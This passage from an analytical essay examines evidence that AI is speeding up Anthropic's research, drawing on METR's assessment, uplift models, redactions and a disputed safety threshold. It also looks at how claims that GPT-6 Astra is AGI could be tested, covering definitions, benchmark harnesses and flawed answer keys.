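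METR (2025) had already tested how good such guesses are. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. METR presented the slowdown as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026. The finding about self-reports remains more relevant. Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that experienced users judge their speed correctly.

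METR could not simply repeat the trial with newer tools because, Kwa explains, AI had become so helpful that developers' preference for using it ruled out a randomised trial. Even a few refusals to work without AI can distort the result. Suppose AI cuts half of a developer's one-hour tasks to 15 minutes each and the other half to 50. The average saving is 46%. If she submits only the second kind because she won't risk having to do the first kind without AI, the trial will find a saving of 17%.

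In METR's survey data, engineers and researchers reported an average gain of around twofold. This is lower than the figure from Anthropic's polls, but it is also self-reported.

### Code share and the automation index

Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share measures who wrote the code and is compatible with almost any speed-up. If people still write 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80% and output has risen fivefold. If people now write only 20 lines a day and Claude writes the other 80, the share is the same but output hasn't changed.

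In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index, which covers the company's AI research as well as its code. By this measure, the share of the work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a systematic error in how Claude judges such work could affect the whole series. Having staff independently rate a sample without knowing the date of the work would help to detect such an error. Even with perfect ratings, the index would show how the company divides its work between people and AI, not whether the work is getting faster, since a company can hand over a quarter of its work without finishing it any sooner.

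### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Kwa tried to infer how much AI speeds up research, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He estimated what he calls researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies one person's total research output.

His simplest model combines the quantity of code a researcher produces, *q*<sub>c</sub>, with the quantity of everything else, *q*<sub>o</sub>, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

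*Y* = *q*<sub>c</sub><sup>*β*</sup> × *q*<sub>o</sub><sup>1−*β*</sup>.

*Y* is research output and *β* is the share of time that went into coding before AI. If AI multiplies the code by *M* and doesn't affect the other work, the uplift is

*U* = *M*<sup>*β*</sup>.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, this gives √8, or 2.83.

This model fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general model with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is low, more of one kind of work is of little use without the other, and when it is high, one can largely replace the other. He assumed that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

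| *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes because the eightfold rise in code is already known. If researchers have cut back on coding, each remaining hour of coding must be extremely productive to yield eight times as much code, and they have gained a lot of time for other work. If they now code most of the day, AI must have raised their hourly speed by less. The close agreement is partly luck, because it is best when *M* is near *e*<sup>2</sup>, or 7.4, and would be weaker for a much larger or smaller rise.

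The estimate is far more sensitive to *β*, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa held it at 0.5 but acknowledged substantial uncertainty. The simple model gives an uplift of 2 if the share was a third and 4.3 if it was 70%.

The eightfold figure may also overstate what the staff produced. AI may speed up routine code more than critical code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did tasks both with and without access to AI, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use it, though the uncertainty was wide. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write programs they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching their agents work,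 which add lines of code but little research.

Kwa estimates that the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, and probably above 2. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. Anthropic could resolve much of the disagreement by measuring how its researchers' use of time has changed and by having people rate the value of a random sample of old and new code.

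An uplift of 2.5 for researchers would not make Anthropic 2.5 times as fast. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

speed-up of the laboratory = (speed-up of its staff)<sup>0.55</sup> × (growth in compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

With compute held constant, multiplying each researcher's output by 2.5 would multiply the laboratory's pace by about 1.7, and multiplying output by 2.83 would multiply the pace by 1.77. Doubling the pace through staff alone would require each researcher to produce 3.5 times as much. The exponents behind these figures are a guess, but they show how Anthropic could say in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace while each researcher got more than twice as much done.

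### Testing agents on research itself

Another approach is to give an agent a research problem and see what it produces. In its July analysis, METR notes some published successes, including AlphaEvolve and AI contributions to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR warns that people mostly report successes and that it is hard to judge how much AI contributed relative to human effort.

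Kirgis and colleagues avoided the first problem by choosing the questions before they knew how the agents would do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may be strict judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the result fits Anthropic's April assessment that the gains were concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement.

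Anthropic's automated researchers did better at reducing faults such as deception in small models, but in that task an evaluator scored every attempt. Much of a laboratory's work has no such score. For example, a researcher has to decide which question to spend a month of computing time on, sometimes long before anyone can tell whether the choice was good.

A failed test of this kind doesn't refute a claim of acceleration, because agents that can't write an acceptable paper may still save researchers weeks of programming. The test is better evidence of how close AI is to doing research without people.

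### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study of a laboratory's overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to a list quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material Anthropic gave them included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, figures on training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, records of code and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of what they could do.

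Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed both the free use and the job offer. It also disclosed that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access, which may be the more serious conflict because it applies to the whole organisation.

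#### The 1.9-fold rise

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one rate of growth to Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to those after it. The acceleration is the ratio of the two,

*a* = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before).

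If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 points a year, *a* would be 1.9. METR estimates *a* at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, according to Brinsa. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, including how difficulty is spread across the tasks. When a model already solves nearly every task on a benchmark, the significance of a few more points depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and METR found that most of these fitted the data about equally well. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, so the newest models, on which the claim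 of acceleration depends, are the hardest to place on the index.

A single large advance could also look like faster growth. Anthropic calculated in the spring that the index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend, but it was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so its score couldn't be used to locate the frontier. From the released models alone, it was reasonable to infer one jump followed by growth at the old rate.

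Evidence from the unreleased models weakened that explanation. Anthropic finished training three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. People who followed only public releases would have missed this evidence.

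#### The choice of baseline

An unusually slow earlier period would make normal progress look like acceleration. If the earlier rate in the example had been 13 points a year instead of 10, the ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. METR says its own estimate could be too high for this reason, among others, and gives reasons to think that Anthropic's early growth was unusually low.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the first explanation is right, part of the 1.9 comes from a baseline that was too low.

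The baseline's start date also matters. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures of capability, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-off jump and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The first reasoning models appeared during METR's baseline period, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so the rate for that period is an average over two different kinds of model. A baseline of only reasoning models might be steeper, but it would contain fewer models and give a less precise estimate.

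METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. This judgement also draws on non-public evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. It applies to well-specified tasks, where a program or another model can grade the answer. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

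### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If a laboratory triples its training compute every year, the extra compute improves its models every year, including during the baseline period. Compute can therefore explain a steeper trend only if its growth sped up, which METR could check against the company's figures. This conclusion covers only training compute. More compute for experiments or more researchers could also help the laboratory find better methods.

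METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It is a judgement, and the public report contains no calculation of it. Some of the interviews support it. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that with AI they now tried many more. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

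The share due to AI probably changed during the year. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this evidence its most direct, and also the hardest to substantiate in public. A rise in early 2026 may therefore have come mostly from human ideas, even if AI was the main cause of continued fast progress in October.

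How the 80% affects the final answer depends on what it is a share of. The natural reading is that it is a share of the increase over the old pace. With *a* = 1.9, that increase is 0.9, of which AI contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and other causes contribute 0.18. This leaves three ways to state how far AI has taken Anthropic towards a doubling.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Value of *a* at which it reaches 2 |
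|---|---|---|---|
| Total pace, compared with the baseline | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Baseline pace plus AI's contribution | 1 + 0.72 | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| Actual pace, compared with the pace without AI | 1.9 / 1.18 | 1.61 | 2.67 |

The last row estimates *A*, the ratio that a claim about AI's effect refers to. It is the lowest of the three because other causes would have raised the pace to 1.18 without AI. All three ratios are below 2 at METR's central estimate of 1.9 and above 2 at the upper end of its interval, 2.8, so we can't tell from the measurement whether AI has doubled the company's pace by any of them. The second and third would also change if AI's true share were 60% or 100%.

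Converting Kwa's central estimate with Greenblatt's rule gave about 1.7 for the spring. This agrees with METR's figures, which is mildly reassuring because one estimate started from merged code and the other from benchmark scores. However, both depend on a rough judgement at the last step, and they cover different periods.

### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks.

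Readers can examine the logic behind the 1.9 figure and see how it changes under other assumptions, but they can't check the evidence on compute or weigh the evidence behind the 80% figure. They also can't judge METR's statement that it found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that statement because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

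Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious argument for withholding methods. It is less convincing for summary figures, such as the growth rate of training compute before and after October 2025, which would help readers test the conclusion without revealing the methods.

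Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would not have changed the estimate of acceleration.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Whether the figure is 1.6 or 2 matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In the system card, the technical document published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic described the test as "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace" of its progress and said it was well short of this.

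METR's review in May concerned an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from that model automating research was very low, but said that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR based its view partly on its own evaluations of the model. It also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By the autumn, that possibility had become the main issue.

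In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, which is consistent with the public statement, but suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

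In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

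Anthropic's published estimates then rose quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, before the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. In November the company told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, while Cotra judged that it already had.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition. Cotra's conclusion is easiest to defend if an overall doubling counts once AI is the main cause. If the doubling must come from AI alone, METR's central figures give 1.6 to 1.7, which supports Anthropic's "not yet". The doubling must also be "sustained", and Anthropic would need to say for how many months. Given METR's margins of error, nobody can say with confidence whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But an early-warning threshold is supposed to prompt precautions before the danger is certain, so a substantial chance of having crossed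 it seems a good enough reason to take them.

Anthropic has reasons to want both a high and a low number. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress appeals to investors, but admitting that it had crossed the threshold would draw closer scrutiny of its safety measures. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. That analysis will be much more useful if it gives the formula for the threshold, the baseline period and the share attributed to AI, so that readers can recalculate the result.

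### Better evidence from inside a laboratory

A laboratory can test whether a new internal model speeds up its research by comparing its own teams, since no identical laboratory exists to serve as a control. It could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams at once and to the other half six weeks later. Everyone would keep the previous model in the meantime, so staff would have less reason to refuse than in a trial that took AI away completely. Before the trial began, each team would register the results it hoped to reach. People who didn't know which teams had the new model would judge the work.

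The experiment would need about 16 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% increase in output from the new model, if the output of similar teams varies by 30%. Fast teams might pass their code to slow ones, which would make the effect look smaller. A team's choice of a better research direction might not produce results within six weeks. The experiment would measure the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain compared with using no AI.

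Anthropic could combine several such trials with a plan for measuring its capability trend. Before the next model finishes training, Anthropic would fix the benchmarks, the baseline and the rule for including unreleased models. It would also have to add harder benchmarks to the index early enough to test both old and new models on them.

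## Testing a claim of general intelligence

Testing a claim of general intelligence requires a definition of AGI, but not an estimate of how fast the developer would have worked without AI. The people who made the boldest claims in September 2026 didn't supply a definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's official account did not use the term, according to The Next Web (2026).

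Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no specific definition or further evidence. According to Fortune (2026), he had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Nobody has shown that Astra can do that.

### Choosing a definition that a system can fail

Testers can use a definition of general intelligence only if it lets them describe a result that would count against the claim. Some of the best-known definitions make this easier than others.

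In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called *Levels of AGI*. It separates performance (how a system compares with people on a given task) from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen standard), as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains. An "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults and a "Virtuoso" at least the 99th, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). A system doesn't need consciousness or a body to be rated, but the tasks have to matter in the real world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general, and they propose five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Testers who use the original scale have to decide which tasks, and how many,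 a system must do well to count as general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper adapts ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each domain contributes 10% of an "AGI score", and only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

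The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, defined general intelligence in 2026 as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires only highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work.

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine of the ten domains and 0 in the other, because it retains nothing new after a session ends. It beats nine in ten skilled adults on a broad list of useful tasks. It also beats the 90th-percentile professional in 70% of desk jobs, but fails in the rest, which require remembering clients and projects for months.

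| Definition | Verdict on the invented system |
|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Expert AGI, if the testers accept the task list as general |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Not AGI, with a score of 90% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not AGI, because it fails in 30% of the occupations |
| OpenAI's charter | AGI, if the other 70% make up most economically valuable work and it needs little supervision |

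A system with the abilities of an ordinary well-educated adult in every domain would score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's. Developers therefore have to name their definition before testing, so that they can't pick whichever one the system meets.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the ten-domain definition of general intelligence highly for breadth because nobody can drop a domain after seeing the results without openly revising the definition. It also finds that the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step. A company and a critic could therefore disagree about whether a chatbot that never starts anything on its own counts as generally intelligent.

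### Combining the domains

Once testers have chosen the domains, they still have to decide how far strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A high score can fully offset a low one if they use the ordinary average, but not at all if they use the minimum. The geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, lies in between.

| Scores in ten domains | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
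|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scores of 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine of 100 and one of 10 | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| Nine of 100 and one of 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

All three belong to one family of averages,

*M<sub>p</sub>* = [(*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *x<sub>n</sub>*<sup>*p*</sup>)/*n*]<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches negative infinity.

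*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that Hendrycks and colleagues' average lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing long-term memories. It earns 9 points for its speed, yet a system that can't retain anything from one session to the next is hard to call generally intelligent. Reynolds adds that many current models are in this position and compensate with very long inputs or an external store of documents.

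The objection matters for claims about partial progress. It doesn't affect the final verdict under Hendrycks and colleagues' rule, because ten scores capped at 100 can average 100 only if every score is 100. But a company that says its model is "90% of the way to AGI" may be describing a system that lacks something essential. Publishing all ten scores prevents this misunderstanding.

Because tests are noisy, requiring a pass in every domain can fail a system that deserves to pass. If such a system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten domains and the errors are independent, its chance of passing them all is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. To have a 90% chance of passing overall, it needs a 99% chance in each domain. A strict rule therefore needs many tasks per domain, and the plan has to specify whether the developers may repeat a domain their system narrowly failed.

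### Checking that the tests measure the construct

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A test of general intelligence can have low construct validity because it leaves out part of general intelligence, or because something unrelated raises or lowers the score.

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark behind much of the excitement about Astra, consists of unfamiliar games on a grid. A system has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and plan its moves. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and the ability to adapt efficiently, but leaves out many other parts of AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that a high score on any benchmark can show that a system performs well on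 that benchmark, but not that it belongs to a new category of intelligence.

Tests built for people don't automatically show whether a machine has general intelligence. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test has usually also learned to read carefully and follow an argument, so a short test can stand in for a wide range of abilities. A language model may know every word on the test without having those other abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore separates the long record of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in humans from the newer choices about how to adapt, weight and certify the tests for machines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers' follow-up to *Levels of AGI*, addresses the same problem by proposing a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

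A practical check is to compare a benchmark result with results on other broad tests. On ARC Prize's own software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If the benchmark measured general ability, an improvement that large should also appear elsewhere. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on the Intelligence Index, a collection of varied tests run by Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra did improve a great deal on some other tests, such as using a computer and reading sheet music, so the ARC-AGI-3 gain isn't isolated, but it is a poor guide to how much the model improved overall. Artificial Analysis soon replaced that version of its index with a harder one, and weaknesses in the old version may explain part of the mismatch.

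The tests also have to suit the definition. GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, is an obvious candidate for testing the definition in its charter. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter post from Tech Trenches, found no GDPval score in the announcement or the accompanying technical document. A high score would not have shown that the system met that definition, because GDPval grades single tasks rather than months in a job, but it would have been more relevant to the charter than a score on puzzle games.

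### Human baselines, budgets and fresh tasks

The meaning of "human level" depends on which humans the testers compare the system with. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level of each game is the median number of moves among the people who finished. Suppose ten people try a level and six finish, in 20, 24, 30, 34, 40 and 50 moves. The baseline is 32 moves, which describes a typical successful player because the four who gave up aren't counted.

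ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. These figures are compatible because people have solved every game, but a typical tester leaves some levels unfinished or takes more moves than the baseline, and both lower the score. Astra's score of 62.7% may therefore be better than the average tester's and still well below the baseline. The comparison is rough because OpenAI gave its estimate alongside results on the public games, while Astra's score comes from a hidden set.

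A test plan also has to specify how efficiency is measured. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its benchmark measures efficiency in moves. Measuring it in money could give a different result. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, while one run of Astra through the hidden games cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

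Fresh private tasks matter because a model may have seen older ones in training, and because repeated use makes a test set less reliable. In OpenAI's cybersecurity results, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had already seen these flaws, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drops don't cleanly measure the effect of prior exposure, but the 100% score alone would have given readers a very different impression of Astra.

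### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The last thing to fix in advance is the harness. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which provides all the information needed to solve each game, and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined this approach in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see only its recent moves and short notes about them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

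The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the history gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version (compaction). The table lists the runs by how much reasoning the testers asked for, with each run's score on the hidden games and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
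|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapter runs were cheaper in every row, so a bigger budget can't explain their higher scores. The two headline scores come from different effort settings, and at equal effort the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter, which suggests that the model spent much of the extra reasoning rediscovering what it had already worked out.

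The case for the adapter is that the game doesn't require players to forget their thoughts after every move. The human testers didn't have to, and OpenAI trains and sells its models with both settings on. The settings aren't specific to ARC-AGI-3, and they also raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairer way to compare models from different companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. This is reasonable, since a capable person who could keep only written notes would learn to write good ones. But a system may not have to pass this test to count as generally intelligent if everyone who uses it will have the memory features switched on.

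Both scores are correct, but they support different claims. The 99.9% is evidence about the system that OpenAI's customers can build with the model, and the 62.7% is better evidence of how the model compares with its rivals. OpenAI's announcement put Astra's 99.9% in a table next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness, and explained Astra's settings only in a footnote. Changing the model under the same harness accounts for 55 of the 92 points between Sol and Astra, and then changing the harness accounts for the other 37. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison. It also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia, so Astra is not the only model that can finish these games if any good harness is allowed.

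A rule about which effort setting to report would also have helped. The Next Web reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, while the published figure matches the result at high effort. OpenAI states that it reports the highest score at any effort. The choice of setting makes little difference here, but with the Standard harness it can change the score by up to 45 points.

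OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the benchmark has no room left to measure improvement. This is fair when Astra uses the adapter. At maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize's view is therefore that an AGI should be able to pass ARC-AGI-3, but that other kinds of system may pass it too.

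### When the test itself is wrong

Another of Astra's headline results was 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. That score is on a corrected second version of the test, which Epoch released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

If a test has 100 problems and the answer key is wrong for 10 of them, a perfect mathematician scores 90. A system that correctly solves 95% of the problems scores about 85 or 86, so the errors lower both scores and narrow the gap between them. A system that scores 97 must have given at least seven of the key's wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen the key.

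An audit that checks only the problems that the best models fail will find mistakes that lower their scores but miss those that raise them, such as a problem that a lucky guess can solve. Correcting only the mistakes it finds raises scores even if no model has improved. It is safer to check every problem, or a random sample, without knowing which ones the models solved. Every older system then has to be retested on the corrected version, since scores on different versions don't show how much a model has improved.

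The scores also need checking. After launch, OpenAI changed the FrontierMath score it listed for Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, according to The Next Web. The corrected top tier has 43 problems, so the first change was a difference of about four problems. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points between runs, which is a good reason to publish the margin of error with the score.

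### Do current systems already qualify?

The research firm Forrester argues that they do. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* cites criteria that Forrester published in August 2025, more than a year before Astra. Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and predicted that a first, "competent" stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030. It judges that Astra has reached this stage. On this view, critics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. People have general intelligence and still make mistakes, need supervision and know little outside their own field, so it seems unfair to expect more of a machine.

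This argument deserves credit for fixing its criteria early, but the criteria are weak. Forrester's general definition requires action across domains, while its first stage requires only effective work within one specific domain under close supervision, which many people would call narrow. The evidence is also thin. Forrester cites the software libraries that Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3 as evidence of tool-building, but ARC Prize observed these in a third harness that let the model run code and wasn't used for either headline score. Forrester also concedes that Astra's learning "dies with the run" and calls collaboration "the thin leg".

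The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote on his blog that Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI despite real advances in areas such as programming, and that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, Expansión reports. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, had earlier drawn up ten tasks as the basis of a bet. On 6 September, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Marcus has money on the outcome, and no judges have confirmed his estimate.

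Walsh is also sceptical, and is confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but his test is too easy for critics to meet, because with enough searching people can find a trivial failure in almost any system, and in most adults. The search is informative only if the testers draw the tasks from a list fixed in advance and give them to people as well.

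Forrester concedes that Astra's learning ends with the session, which is a strong reason to answer no under the ten-domain definition, because such a system probably doesn't meet the requirement for long-term memory storage. OpenAI lets Astra keep searchable notes during long programming sessions, so the answer may depend on whether external notes count as the system's memory. Astra is further from meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition on the public evidence, since nobody has shown that it outperforms top professionals in every desk job. A yes is easier to defend under *Levels of AGI* or OpenAI's charter, but only after someone has specified the tasks or the work and tested Astra on them, and the launch results don't come from such a test.

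### Who decides

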